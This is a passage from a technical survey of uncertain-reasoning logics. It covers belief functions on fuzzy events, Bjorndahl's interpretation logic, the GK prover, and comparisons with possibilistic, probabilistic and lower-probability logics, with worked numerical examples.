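*A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (Bjorndahl 2025) proposes treating combination as ordinary conjunction. The meaning of a statement can vary from world to world. A statement ψ assigns to each world x a set of worlds ψ(x), which is the correct interpretation of ψ if x is the actual world. It is true at x if x belongs to ψ(x).

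In Bjorndahl's example, a friend looks at a fair coin and says "heads". The friend is accurate with probability 0.6, says "heads" regardless with probability 0.2, and says "tails" regardless with probability 0.2. The statement entails that the coin landed heads if the friend is accurate, but gives no information about the coin if the friend always says "heads". After we hear the statement, the probability of heads is 0.8, but the probability that the statement entails heads is 0.6. Bjorndahl proves that this second quantity, the probability that the evidence entails a proposition given that the evidence is true, is always a belief function.

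Bjorndahl's logic combines two statements by intersecting their interpretations at each world separately, whereas Dempster's rule intersects every interpretation of one statement with every interpretation of the other. Counting the friend's statement twice would raise the belief in heads from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 under Dempster's rule. In Bjorndahl's logic, the conjunction of a statement with itself has the same interpretation as the statement, so the belief stays at 0.6. The logic needs no assumption of independence, because the probabilities of the worlds already include any dependence between the sources.

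This approach requires a probability for every world, and so for the facts that the evidence is about. Belief functions were meant to make this unnecessary. The approach also still involves normalisation, because conditioning on the evidence removes any world where two statements have incompatible interpretations and their conjunction is therefore false. Bjorndahl describes the study of this kind of combination as ongoing.

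### Reporting conflict

Other recent work represents the conflict explicitly. Frittella, Kozhemiachenko and colleagues adapt Dempster's rule to a four-valued logic, in which a source may report a statement as true, false, both or neither, so contradictory reports need not have an empty intersection. Tammet's *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (2026) describes GK, a theorem prover that attaches four numbers to an answer: the support for it, the support against it, the conflict and the ignorance. GK deals with the same problems without using mass functions or Dempster's rule.

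Suppose one source supports "a is a bird" to degree 0.5, another supports "a is not a bird" to degree 0.5, and the rule that birds fly has confidence 0.9. A prover that searches only for proofs of "a flies" finds one with value 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and misses the evidence against its premise. GK first compares the evidence for and against the premise. The two sides are equally strong, so it does not apply the rule. It reports complete ignorance about whether a flies and gives the disputed premise as the reason.

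Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.3 that a flies. It assigns a belief of 1/3 to a being a bird, for the case where only the first source is reliable, and multiplies this by 0.9. If the numbers are probabilities of reliability, 0.3 is the probability that the evidence proves that a flies. GK's answer follows from a more cautious policy, under which equal and opposite evidence cancels out.

The difference is larger for rules with exceptions. Suppose Tweety is certainly a bird, birds fly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and a source says with confidence 0.9 that Tweety doesn't fly. GK gives support of 0.1 for flying and 0.9 against. If we instead wrote the rule about birds as an ordinary conditional with mass 1, Dempster's rule would discard the source's 0.9 as conflict and give flying support of 1.

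Like Provan's system, GK also tracks premises that several proofs share so that it doesn't count them twice. But it treats two identical statements as separate sources if the user enters them separately, so the user has the same responsibility as with Saffiotti's Tell command. Because first-order proof search may never end, GK limits its searches and marks any calculation it detects is incomplete. Tammet stresses that the numbers measure the available support from proofs, not the probability that an answer is true.

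## Belief functions for vague propositions

In the logic of Dubois and colleagues, "the storm hit" is either true or false in each world, and only the statement that it is believed has a degree of truth. But "the storm was severe" can be partly true even when we know everything about the storm. Evidence can be vague too. Flaminio, Godo and Kroupa argue in *Belief functions on MV-algebras of fuzzy sets* that a witness's description is usually both imprecise and uncertain. To reason about vague propositions, a belief logic needs intermediate truth values in its inner layer as well as its outer one.

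### Events with degrees

Suppose the wind reached force 8, 10 or 12 on the Beaufort scale, and treat these as the only three worlds. Let "the storm was severe" be true to degree 0.2 at force 8, 0.7 at force 10 and 1 at force 12. The proposition corresponds to a fuzzy set, which is a function from worlds to [0,1], instead of a set of worlds. An ordinary or "crisp" set is the special case where all the values are 0 or 1.

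The Łukasiewicz connectives apply to these functions world by world, so "the storm was not severe" has the values 0.8, 0.3 and 0. Here, an MV-algebra is a collection of such functions that contains the constant 0 and is closed under negation and ⊕. MV-algebras are to Łukasiewicz logic what Boolean algebras of sets are to classical logic. The probability of a fuzzy event is its average truth value, weighted by the probabilities of the worlds. If the three winds are equally probable, "the storm was severe" has a probability of about 0.63.

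For belief, we need to know how far a focal set lies inside an event. With fuzzy sets this can be a matter of degree, which gives the general form

Bel(b) = Σ m(a) · I(a ⊆ b),

where the sum runs over the focal sets a, and I(a ⊆ b) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far a is included in b. For crisp sets it is 1 or 0, and we recover the usual definition. Since Zadeh and Smets first extended belief functions to fuzzy events, researchers have tried several measures of inclusion.

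### Crisp and fuzzy focal sets

Tomáš Kroupa kept the focal sets crisp. In his definition, I(E ⊆ b) is the lowest value that b takes in any world of E. Suppose that the coastal observer, who is reliable with probability 0.8, reports a wind of at least force 10. The mass is then 0.8 on {force 10, force 12} and 0.2 on Ω, so

Bel(severe) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60.

Flaminio, Godo and Marchioni, in *Belief Functions on MV-algebras of Fuzzy Events Based on Fuzzy Evidence*, allow the focal sets to be fuzzy as well. They define the degree of inclusion I(a ⊆ b) as the lowest value, over all worlds w, of the Łukasiewicz implication from a(w) to b(w). This degree is 1 if b is at least as true as a in every world. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the largest amount by which a exceeds b. If a is crisp, the result is the same as Kroupa's.

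Now let the observer report that the waves were high, which is true to degree 0.4 at force 8, 0.9 at force 10 and 1 at force 12. The implications from "high waves" to "severe" have the values 0.8, 0.8 and 1, so the inclusion is 0.8 and

Bel(severe) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

To apply Kroupa's definition to this report, we must decide which winds count as producing high waves. The belief is 0.84 if only force 12 counts, 0.60 if force 10 counts too, and 0.20 if all three count.

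We could also divide the mass of 0.8 among these three crisp sets. {force 12} is the set of worlds where "high waves" is true to more than 0.9, so it gets a tenth of the mass. {force 10, force 12} gets half, for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9, and Ω gets the remaining four tenths. Flaminio and colleagues use this method to find crisp masses that reproduce the beliefs in all crisp events. For example, the belief in "at least force 10" is 0.48 either way. But for "severe" the divided masses give

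0.08 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.7 + 0.52 × 0.2 = 0.464,

not 0.68. Beliefs in crisp events therefore do not determine beliefs in vague ones when focal sets can be fuzzy.

They do in Kroupa's theory. The belief in "severe" is the average, over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the belief that the storm was severe at least to degree t. For the observer's crisp report, this belief is 1 for thresholds up to 0.2, 0.8 from there up to 0.7, and 0 above that, and the average is again 0.60. A function on fuzzy events is a belief function in Kroupa's sense if it is an ordinary belief function on the crisp events and obeys this averaging rule. (The overview by Flaminio, Godo and Kroupa states the theorem without the averaging rule, but the value of 0.68 shows that the rule is necessary.)

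Belief functions with fuzzy focal sets are also totally monotone when "and" is interpreted as the minimum and "or" as the maximum. In the overview, it was still an open problem whether total monotonicity is enough to characterise them.

### Descriptions that nobody fits

Flaminio, Godo and Marchioni illustrate their definition with a murder story adapted from Smets. A janitor reports seeing a small man run from the scene. The suspects are Peter, who is tall, Paul, who is fairly small, and Mary, who is small and has short hair, so she could be mistaken for a man. "Small and looking like a man" is true of Peter to degree 0, of Paul to degree 0.7 and of Mary to degree 0.5. If the janitor's report has mass α and the remaining mass is on the whole set of suspects, the belief that Paul did it is 0.5α. If the report's focal set were the crisp set {Paul, Mary} instead, this belief would be 0.

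Flaminio and colleagues present this positive belief as an advantage of fuzzy evidence, but they also calculate a belief of 0.3α in Peter, who does not fit the description at all, and the same belief in a contradiction. This happens because no suspect fits the description to a degree above 0.7, so even the empty set includes the description to degree 0.3. Much of the belief in Paul therefore comes from a mismatch between the report and the list of suspects.

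A fuzzy set is normalised if it has the value 1 in at least one world. A focal set that is not normalised represents partly inconsistent information, much as mass on the empty set does in the crisp case. The intersection of two normalised focal sets may not be normalised, so combining evidence by a fuzzy version of Dempster's rule can introduce such inconsistency.

The overview proposes "soft normalisation", which discards focal sets whose highest value is below a chosen threshold and scales up the masses of the rest. This remedy is crude, since in the murder story any threshold above 0.7 removes the janitor's report completely and leaves only ignorance.

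### One family of modal logics

In 2013, Flaminio and colleagues turned these definitions into logics. The inner formulas take values in a finite set {0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1}, and k = 10 is enough for the storm example. Bφ is still short for P□φ, but □φ can now take values between 0 and 1.

The models are Kripke models in which one world can be accessible from another to a degree. The value of □φ at w is the lowest value, over all worlds v, of the implication from "v is accessible from w" to "φ is true at v". This is the degree to which the fuzzy set of worlds accessible from w is included in φ. These fuzzy sets are the focal sets, and averaging the values of □φ with P gives the general form of belief above.

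The basic logic, called Λₖ, has three axioms for the box:

- □1
- (□φ∧□ψ) → □(φ∧ψ)
- □(r→φ) ≡ (r→□φ), for each truth constant r

It also has a rule for inferring □φ→□ψ from φ→ψ. Boxes cannot be nested. The outer layer uses Łukasiewicz logic with rational constants. Its axioms for P are like those of the earlier belief logic, except that the connectives inside P are now many-valued too.

Axiom K, □(φ→ψ) → (□φ→□ψ), is missing because it fails for fuzzy focal sets. Suppose all the mass is on "the waves were high", and "the harbour was dangerous" is true to degree 0.4 at force 8 and 1 at the other two forces. The conditional "if the harbour was dangerous, the wind was at least force 10" then has the value 0.6 at force 8 and 1 elsewhere. Both this conditional and "the harbour was dangerous" are fully believed, because each is at least as true as "the waves were high" at every force. But "the wind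 was at least force 10" is false at force 8, so its belief is only 0.6.

Graded modus ponens therefore fails too, because it would require a belief of 1. Force 8 belongs to the focal set only to degree 0.4, so a proposition can be true there only to degree 0.4 and still be fully believed. Two premises can both fall short of full truth in this way, and their shortfalls add up in the conclusion. This is a serious drawback of fuzzy evidence, since graded modus ponens was the simplest rule for reasoning from partial beliefs.

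Adding K as an axiom restores the rule and makes accessibility crisp. Another possible addition is axiom T, □φ→φ, which makes every world fully accessible from itself and so makes every focal set normalised. The two axioms yield four logics:

| Axioms added to Λₖ | Focal sets |
|---|---|
| None | Any fuzzy sets |
| K | Crisp sets, including the empty set |
| T | Normalised fuzzy sets |
| K and T | Non-empty crisp sets |

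With T, one can prove Br ≡ r for every constant r of the inner logic, so a proposition that is true to degree 0.3 in every world is believed to degree 0.3. Without T, only r→Br is provable. The converse, Br→r, fails for the janitor's report because it gives the constant 0 a positive belief.

Flaminio and colleagues prove all four logics complete for finite sets of premises, each with respect to its own kind of belief function. The proof, again by translation into Łukasiewicz logic, requires finitely many inner formulas up to equivalence, so they restrict the inner layer to finitely many truth values. If truth values can be anywhere in [0,1], even one variable p produces infinitely many inequivalent formulas, such as p, p⊕p and p⊕p⊕p. Flaminio and colleagues leave that case for future work and suggest aiming for a weaker, Pavelka-style completeness, in which proofs only approximate the correct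 degrees.

### A box on either side of probability

Corsi and colleagues return to events that are either true or false, but they also apply a box to graded statements. In their models, each world has its own probability distribution over the worlds, so "φ is probable" is a vague proposition whose truth value varies from world to world. An S5 accessibility relation divides the worlds into groups. The value of a boxed graded statement at a world is the lowest value the statement has in that world's group, just as Kroupa's definition takes the lowest value in a crisp focal set.

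In one of their examples, five worlds form the groups {v₁, v₂, v₃} and {v₄, v₅}, and φ is false only in v₂. The distribution at v₁ gives each world 1/5. The one at v₂ gives 1/3 to each world in the first group, and the one at v₃ gives 1/4 to v₂, 1/4 to v₃ and 1/2 to v₄. At v₁, the three main kinds of formula have these values:

| Formula | What it expresses | Calculation | Value at v₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
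| Pφ | Probability | 1 − 1/5 | 4/5 |
| P□φ | Belief | Probability of {v₄, v₅}, where φ is known | 2/5 |
| □Pφ | Lower probability | Lowest of 4/5, 2/3 and 3/4 | 2/3 |

Neither belief nor lower probability can exceed Pφ, but either can exceed the other. If the distribution at v₁ put all its weight on v₄, then P□φ would be 1 at v₁, while □Pφ would still be 2/3.

The proof system combines the S5 axioms for classical formulas, the 1995 axioms for P, and a many-valued version of S5 for the graded formulas. Corsi and colleagues prove it complete for finite sets of premises in two fragments. The first contains Łukasiewicz combinations of formulas P□φ. Its completeness with respect to belief functions follows from the 2003 theorem of Godo, Hájek and Esteva. The second contains such combinations of formulas □Pφ. Its completeness with respect to lower probabilities is new, and it is decidable because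 finite models are enough for it.

The full language has no completeness theorem yet, which is unfortunate because its main attraction is that a single formula can involve both measures. For example, □Pφ→P□φ belongs to neither fragment. It is completely true when the lower probability of φ is no greater than the belief in φ.

Adding axioms can also make □P itself behave like a narrower kind of measure. One axiom makes it a probability, and a different one makes it a necessity measure. To make it a belief function, Corsi and colleagues express total monotonicity with an infinite list of axioms, which P□ does not need.

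### What the degrees mean

When events and evidence are vague, a number between 0 and 1 can be the truth value of an event, the degree to which a world belongs to a focal set, or a mass. The value of Bφ combines all three, so it is harder to interpret than an ordinary degree of belief. For example, the observer's report of at least force 10 gave "severe" a belief of 0.60, and it has a good chance of showing that the storm was fairly severe. A mass of 0.5 on {force 12} and 0.5 on Ω gives the same belief, but this evidence has an even chance of showing that the storm was completely severe.

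The logic can still distinguish the two bodies of evidence. With k + 1 truth values, the strong conjunction of k copies of a formula is 1 if the formula is completely true and 0 otherwise. Applying this construction to 0.7→φ gives the crisp event "the storm was severe at least to degree 0.7", which has belief 0.8 on the first body of evidence and 0.5 on the second. The beliefs in such crisp events fully determine Kroupa's belief functions, so vague events are a convenience. Only fuzzy focal sets add something that crisp events cannot express.

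Belief also no longer measures only evidence. When all the mass is on Ω, "the storm was severe" still has belief 0.2, because it is true to at least degree 0.2 whatever the wind was. "The storm was severe or not severe" has belief 1 if "or" is the strong disjunction, but 0.7 if it is the weak one.

Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2015), in *Coherence in the aggregate*, use bets to give the degrees a practical meaning. In their example, a global health agency wants to know whether the outbreak of a disease will be aggressive, a claim that can be true to any degree. Each national organisation reports a degree and has its own degree of reliability. A bookmaker sets prices for bets on such events, and a gambler can take either side of each bet. On the "pessimistic" rule, a bet pays the lowest value, across the organisations, of the implication from an organisation's reliability to the degree it reports.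 The bookmaker can avoid a sure loss if and only if the prices extend to a belief function with fuzzy focal sets.

This result combines two earlier ones. Jean-Yves Jaffray derived ordinary belief functions from bets that pay only if the available information entails the event, and Daniele Mundici derived probabilities of fuzzy events from bets that pay in proportion to how true the event is.

However, the meaning of the prices depends on the payment rule, which can be odd. If the only organisation has reliability 0.4 and reports that the outbreak was not aggressive at all, a bet that it was aggressive still pays 0.6, and so does a bet on a contradiction. Requiring at least one fully reliable organisation prevents payments on contradictions. Even then, an organisation's reliability is its degree of membership in a focal set, unlike the coastal observer's, which was the chance that a report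 was trustworthy. One therefore can't simply estimate an organisation's reliability from how often it has been right.

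## Comparison with probabilistic and possibilistic logic

When propositions are either true or false, probability measures and necessity measures are both special kinds of belief function. A logic of belief functions can therefore describe more states of opinion than probabilistic or possibilistic logic. But because it assumes less, fewer conclusions may follow from the same premises.

### Three kinds of opinion

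Probabilities, necessity measures and belief functions differ even in the pairs of values they allow for a single proposition p and its negation ¬p. Under a probability, the two numbers add up to 1, as in (0.8, 0.2). Under a necessity measure, at least one of them is 0, as in the coastal observer's (0.8, 0). Belief functions allow any two non-negative numbers that add up to at most 1. For example, a mass function with 0.4 on Mod(p), 0.3 on Mod(¬p) and 0.3 on Ω gives the pair (0.4, 0.3), which is not possible under a probability or a necessity measure.

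Such pairs arise when sources disagree. After the passenger's report that the ferry ran, Dempster's rule gave a belief of about 0.39 that it was cancelled and 0.31 that it was not. Turning these beliefs into a probability would require dividing the remaining 0.3 between the two answers without evidence for how to divide it, and turning them into a necessity measure would require reducing one of them to 0.

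If we plot the pairs as points, belief functions fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Probabilities lie on the slanted side and necessity measures on the other two. Corsi, Flaminio and Hosni (2023) explain in *A logico-geometric comparison of coherence for non-additive uncertainty measures* that, for longer lists of propositions also, the values that belief functions can give are exactly the weighted averages of values that necessity measures can give. This is because each focal set E, taken alone, defines a necessity measure with the value 1 for whatever E entails and 0 for everything else. A belief function averages these measures, using the masses as weights.

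Dubois and colleagues recover the two special cases by adding one axiom to FB(MEL, Ł), their belief logic:

- Probability: B(φ∨ψ) ≡ Bφ ⊕ (Bψ ⊖ B(φ∧ψ))
- Necessity: B(φ∧ψ) ≡ Bφ ∧ Bψ

The last ∧ is the minimum of two degrees of belief.

The probability axiom leaves only single-world focal sets, because it requires Bel(φ) + Bel(¬φ) = 1 and a larger set can leave φ undecided.

The necessity axiom makes the focal sets nested. Suppose E and F are focal sets and neither contains the other. Then neither lies inside E∩F, so the belief in E exceeds the belief in E∩F by at least m(E), and the belief in F exceeds it by at least m(F). The smaller of the two beliefs is therefore greater than the belief in E∩F, which contradicts the axiom. If we add both axioms, all the mass must be on one world, and every belief is 0 or 1.

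The observer's evidence and the harbour clerk's each satisfy the necessity axiom, but their combination under Dempster's rule does not. The combination gives p a belief of 0.8 and p→q a belief of 0.7, but it gives their conjunction 0.56 instead of the 0.7 that the axiom requires.

### As strong as the weakest premise

Possibilistic logic is built on the necessity axiom. Dubois, Lang and Prade, in *Possibilistic logic* (1994), present it as a logic for incomplete evidence and partly inconsistent knowledge. In its basic form, a formula is a pair (φ, α), where φ is a classical formula and α is a lower bound on its necessity. The main rule is a weighted modus ponens:

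from (φ, α) and (φ→ψ, β) infer (ψ, min(α, β)).

Dubois and Prade's *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic* (2025) traces the idea that a conclusion is as strong as its weakest premise back to Theophrastus, Aristotle's successor. In the storm example, (p, 0.8) and (p→q, 0.7) yield (q, 0.7).

The rule follows from the necessity axiom because the belief in φ∧(φ→ψ) is the minimum of the beliefs in φ and φ→ψ, and this conjunction entails ψ.

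We can also check the result in the models. A formula (φ, α) limits the possibility of every world where φ is false to 1 − α. With these two premises, w₁ (storm and cancellation) keeps possibility 1, w₂ (storm but no cancellation) gets 0.3, and the two worlds without a storm get 0.2. The necessity of q is 1 minus the highest possibility of a world where q is false, or 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The corresponding mass function has the nested focal sets {w₁}, {w₁, w₂} and Ω, with masses 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2.

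Read as a statement about reliability, this mass function means that both sources are reliable with probability 0.7. The clerk, in other words, is never reliable unless the observer is too. The three values for q thus reflect three assumptions about the sources, and the differences grow as an argument gets longer:

| Assumption | Belief in q | Belief in a conclusion that needs ten premises of degree 0.9 |
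|---|---|---|
| None | At least 0.5 | At least 0 |
| Independent sources | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Nested focal sets | At least 0.7 | At least 0.9 |

If the degrees are chances of reliability, possibilistic logic gives bounds that are too high unless the sources depend on each other in this extreme way. In a lottery with ten tickets and one winner, each statement "ticket i will lose" has probability 0.9, but the ten statements can't all be true, so the correct bound for their conjunction is 0. In possibilistic logic, giving each statement a necessity of 0.9 contradicts the certainty that some ticket wins.

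Possibilistic logic can use labels such as "fairly certain" and "very certain" as weights instead of numbers, because its rules only compare weights. The rules take the weaker of two labels, which doesn't require adding or multiplying them. One drawback is that a proof with a single weak premise counts the same as a proof with several equally weak ones. Dubois and Prade describe a variant that keeps the whole list of weights used in a proof and ranks proofs by comparing the lists.

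Possibilistic logic can also combine sources by operating on formulas, which FB(MEL, Ł) cannot do. If two observers each report the storm with weight 0.8, putting their formulas in one list leaves the weight at 0.8, which is suitable when one may have copied the other. Alternatively, we can multiply the possibilities that the two sources assign to each world. The method in Dubois and Prade's survey then adds the formula (p∨p, 1 − 0.2 × 0.2), which raises the weight of p to 0.96, as under Dempster's rule. But the two approaches differ for the observer and the clerk, where multiplying possibilities still gives q a necessity of 0.7 because the result has to remain a necessity measure.

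### When premises conflict

The inconsistency level of a set of weighted formulas is the highest weight with which they prove a contradiction. Formulas with weights above this level are consistent with each other, so one can still reason from them and ignore the rest.

Suppose the passenger's report is (¬q, 0.5). It contradicts (q, 0.7), so the inconsistency level is 0.5. The observer's and the clerk's formulas are above that level, so q keeps its weight of 0.7. Under Dempster's rule, the passenger's report lowered the belief in q from 0.56 to 0.39.

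In belief logic, the premises Bel(p) ≥ 0.8, Bel(p→q) ≥ 0.7 and Bel(¬q) ≥ 0.5 are consistent, because q and ¬q can both have belief 0.5. But if we raise the last bound to 0.6, no belief function satisfies all three, and every formula follows from them. In possibilistic logic, (q, 0.7) would still be a meaningful conclusion. Belief logic therefore tolerates mild disagreement, but gives no meaningful conclusions when the disagreement is too strong. Possibilistic logic treats any disagreement as inconsistency, but it can still draw meaningful conclusions.

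This makes possibilistic logic useful for rules with exceptions. Suppose the rules "birds fly" and "birds have wings" have weight 0.6, and "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly" have weight 0.9. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies. If we learn that Tweety is a penguin, the inconsistency level rises to 0.6, so we no longer use the rule that birds fly, and we conclude that Tweety doesn't fly. According to Dubois and Prade, we can compute suitable weights from the rules themselves, and more specific rules generally get higher weights.

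The rule that birds have wings drops out too, although it plays no part in the conflict. Dubois and Prade call this loss of unrelated formulas the "drowning effect". If we instead treat the weights as independent reliabilities and use Dempster's rule, the conflict only reduces the belief that Tweety has wings from 0.54 to about 0.48. Possibilistic logic can also avoid the effect, but with more work. One method records how strongly the formulas support each statement and its negation, and accepts a conclusion if the argument for it is stronger than the objections to that argument's premises.

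### Why belief and probability often give the same bound

The bound of 0.5 for q holds in both belief logic and probability logic, because the two logics give the same best lower bound for any conclusion ψ when every premise is a lower bound of the form Bel(φ) ≥ r.

Every probability measure is a belief function, so any bound that holds for all belief functions satisfying the premises also holds for all probability measures satisfying them.

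For the other direction, take any belief function that satisfies the premises, and move the mass of each focal set E to a single world in E. If ψ is false somewhere in E, choose a world where it is false. Otherwise, choose any world in E. The result is a probability P with two useful properties:

- P(φ) ≥ Bel(φ) for every φ, because the mass of a focal set inside Mod(φ) stays inside Mod(φ). P therefore satisfies all the premises.
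- P(ψ) = Bel(ψ), because the only masses that end up in worlds where ψ is true are those of the focal sets that entail ψ.

For every belief function that satisfies the premises, some probability also satisfies them and gives ψ the same value. The lowest possible value of ψ is therefore the same in both logics, and the premises are consistent in one exactly when they are consistent in the other.

In the storm example, the mass function with 0.5 on {w₁}, 0.3 on {w₁, w₂} and 0.2 on {w₁, w₃, w₄} gives q the minimum belief of 0.5. Since q is false in w₂ and w₄, we move the 0.3 to w₂ and the 0.2 to w₄. The resulting probabilities are 0.8 for p, 0.7 for p→q and 0.5 for q.

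The choice of worlds depends on ψ, so in general no single probability matches all the beliefs. For example, the vacuous belief function gives both p and ¬p the value 0, but a probability that gives p the value 0 must give ¬p the value 1. The result therefore covers one lower bound at a time, and fails for a conclusion such as "the beliefs in p and ¬p add up to 1".

It also fails when the premises include upper bounds. Consider someone with hardly any evidence about the storm:

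Bel(p) ≤ 0.1 and Bel(¬p) ≤ 0.1.

Suppose the premises are that p and ¬p each have a value of at most 0.1. No probability function satisfies both, since the probabilities of p and ¬p must add up to 1. The premises are therefore contradictory in probability logic, and everything follows from them. Many belief functions satisfy them, including the vacuous one. In belief logic, the premises mean that at most 0.1 of the mass is on sets that entail p and at most 0.1 on sets that entail ¬p, so the probability that the evidence leaves p undecided, P(◇p∧◇¬p), is at least 0.8.

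Even a single upper bound has different consequences in probabilistic logic and in belief-function logic. P(p) ≤ 0.1 implies P(¬p) ≥ 0.9, whereas Bel(p) ≤ 0.1 implies only that the plausibility of ¬p is at least 0.9 and leaves Bel(¬p) unconstrained.

### Lower and upper probabilities

A third alternative is to represent uncertainty by a set of probability measures. A proposition's lower probability is the lowest value any measure in the set assigns to it, and its upper probability is the highest. For Ellsberg's urn, with one measure for each possible proportion of black to yellow balls, drawing black has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3.

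The lower probabilities for the urn form a belief function, but those for Walley's two coin tosses do not.

Halpern and Pucella (2002), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities*, use the language of linear inequalities and replace the additivity axiom by a rule for counting. Let U(φ) be the upper probability of φ. Suppose that in every world at least k of the formulas φ₁, …, φₘ are true, and that in every world where φ is true at least k + n of them are. Then

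U(φ₁) + … + U(φₘ) ≥ k + n·U(φ).

This holds because some probability in the set gives φ its upper value, and under that probability at least k + n·U(φ) of the formulas are true on average. That average is the sum of the formulas' probabilities, which cannot exceed the sum of their upper probabilities.

Simpler axioms, modelled on additivity for two disjoint events, are not enough to characterise upper probabilities. In one of Halpern and Pucella's examples, there are four possibilities, a, b, c and d, and each pair drawn from a, b and c has an upper probability of 1/2. The three pairs contain each of a, b and c twice, so the counting rule requires 3/2 ≥ 2·U({a, b, c}), and the upper probability of {a, b, c} is at most 3/4. The simpler axioms would allow any value below 7/8.

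Halpern and Pucella prove that finitely many instances of the counting rule are enough for a frame of a given size, but their proof gives no estimate of how many. They use this result to show that their axiom system is complete.

The equal-bounds argument extends to this logic. If lower probabilities satisfy a list of lower bounds, then every measure in the set satisfies them too, and on a finite frame we can choose a measure that gives ψ exactly its lower probability. Probabilities, belief functions and lower probabilities therefore give the same best lower bound on ψ. Total monotonicity, the defining property of belief functions, does not affect this bound when the premises only set lower bounds.

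Upper bounds can distinguish belief functions from lower probabilities. Suppose that three possibilities a, b and c each have belief 0 on their own, while {a, b} and {b, c} each have belief 0.4. The two pairs must then be focal sets with mass 0.4 each, which leaves at most 0.2 for {a, c}. With lower probabilities, {a, c} can also have 0.4. This happens, for example, with three probability measures, where the first gives 0.4 to a and 0.6 to b, the second gives 0.4 to b and 0.6 to c, and the third gives 0.4 to c and 0.6 to a.

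The difference disappears if we consider only the three pairs, because a belief function with mass 0.2 on each single possibility and 0.4 on the whole set also gives each pair 0.4. Corsi, Flaminio and Hosni (2021), who give this example in *When Belief Functions and Lower Probabilities are Indistinguishable*, prove that whenever there are at least three possibilities, there is a set of events for which exactly the same values are compatible with belief functions and with lower probabilities, although those values still distinguish probabilities from necessity measures.

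For the three pairs, the conditions on the values are simple. All of them must lie between 0 and 1, and in addition:

| Measure | Condition on the values of {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} |
|---|---|
| Probability | They add up to exactly 2 |
| Necessity | At least one is 0 |
| Belief function | They add up to at most 2 |
| Lower probability | They add up to at most 2 |

Corsi and colleagues note that this does not happen for every set of events, and that adding the three single possibilities is enough to separate the two measures again. They define compatibility through bets. Another test uses *scoring rules*, which penalise someone according to how far their degrees of belief are from the truth. In *Scoring Rules for Belief Functions and Imprecise Probabilities* (2021), the same three researchers found that a comparison based on these rules does distinguish belief functions from imprecise probabilities.

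### What the extra generality costs

We need n − 1 numbers to specify a probability on n worlds. A necessity measure also needs n − 1, since the possibility of each world determines it and at least one of these possibilities must be 1. A belief function needs 2ⁿ − 2, because any non-empty set of worlds can have its own mass. The counts are 3, 3 and 14 for the four worlds of the storm example, and 7, 7 and 254 for eight worlds.

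The gap is much smaller when reasoning from a few premises, because this does not require specifying a complete measure. Deciding whether a set of inequalities is satisfiable is NP-complete for probabilities and belief functions, and Halpern and Pucella prove the same for upper probabilities.

Inference in basic possibilistic logic is easier to automate than in the other logics. A conclusion (φ, α) follows exactly when φ follows classically from the formulas whose weights are at least α. To find the highest such α, we can sort the premises by weight and repeatedly halve the range of weights that remain, using an ordinary theorem prover for each test. A thousand different weights require about ten tests. Alternatively, a single resolution rule is enough to find every conclusion with its best weight:

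from (¬φ∨ψ, α) and (φ∨χ, β) infer (ψ∨χ, min(α, β)).

Dubois and Prade point out that the corresponding rule for probability, which replaces the minimum with max(0, α + β − 1), is incomplete, just as graded modus ponens was not enough for belief functions. Perhaps unsurprisingly, Sossai and colleagues used possibilistic logic for the robot that had to recalculate its position at every moment.

Possibilistic logic is simple partly because its language is restricted. A set of weighted formulas can express several lower bounds together, but not a disjunction of bounds or the negation of one. Generalised possibilistic logic removes this restriction. Its atoms Nα(φ) mean that the necessity of φ is at least α, and the classical connectives combine them, so it can distinguish ¬Nα(p) from Nα(¬p), as the other two-layer logics do. The degrees come from a finite scale, and if the scale contains only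 0 and 1, the logic is MEL.

Dubois and Prade use generalised possibilistic logic to reason about explicit ignorance and to interpret programs with rules such as "conclude a from b unless c is known". A set of basic possibilistic formulas always has one least committed model, which gives all the best bounds, but the generalised logic also allows disjunctions of bounds, which may have several such models. Satisfiability is still in NP, because a satisfiable formula with r atoms has a model where at most r + 1 worlds are possible. *A Modal Logic for Possibilistic Reasoning with Fuzzy Formal Contexts* (Howlader and Liau, 2025) applies graded boxes of this kind to data about how strongly objects have certain attributes.

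### Choosing between them

Corsi and colleagues' 2023 comparison of betting arguments helps explain when each numerical theory is appropriate. In Bruno de Finetti's setting, a bookmaker announces a price for each bet, a gambler may take either side, and everyone eventually learns the truth. The bookmaker can avoid a sure loss only if the prices are probabilities. Jaffray's bets, which pay only if the available information entails the event, lead to belief functions instead. In Peter Walley's version, everyone again learns the truth, but buying and selling prices may differ, which leads to lower and upper probabilities.

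A ferry passenger deciding whether to book a hotel cares whether the ferry is cancelled, not whether anyone can prove it. Probability suits this decision and avoids Pearl's problem with the sandwich bet. Its defenders can add that when the evidence sets only lower bounds, belief logic gives no better bound than probability for any conclusion. If the passenger knows only that the probability lies within some range, a set of probabilities can express this directly. Such sets can also represent cases like Walley's coins, which no belief function fits.

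An insurer that pays only for proven storm damage needs to know how likely the evidence is to establish the claim, and Jaffray's bets match this question closely. The insurer may also want to assume that there is little evidence either way, which is inconsistent in probability logic. Possibilistic logic can express that assumption, but it treats two witnesses who partly support opposite answers as inconsistent. This example is the best case for belief functions, but it depends on the degrees being meaningful as numbers.

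Exact numerical weights are often hard to justify. An engineer writing rules for an expert system may be able to say which ones are more reliable without having a basis for choosing between 0.7 and 0.8. Possibilistic logic needs only the ranking, and its conclusions do not change if we replace the weights with others in the same order. Dubois and Prade recommend it for beliefs that people accept and reason from, where some are more firmly entrenched than others.
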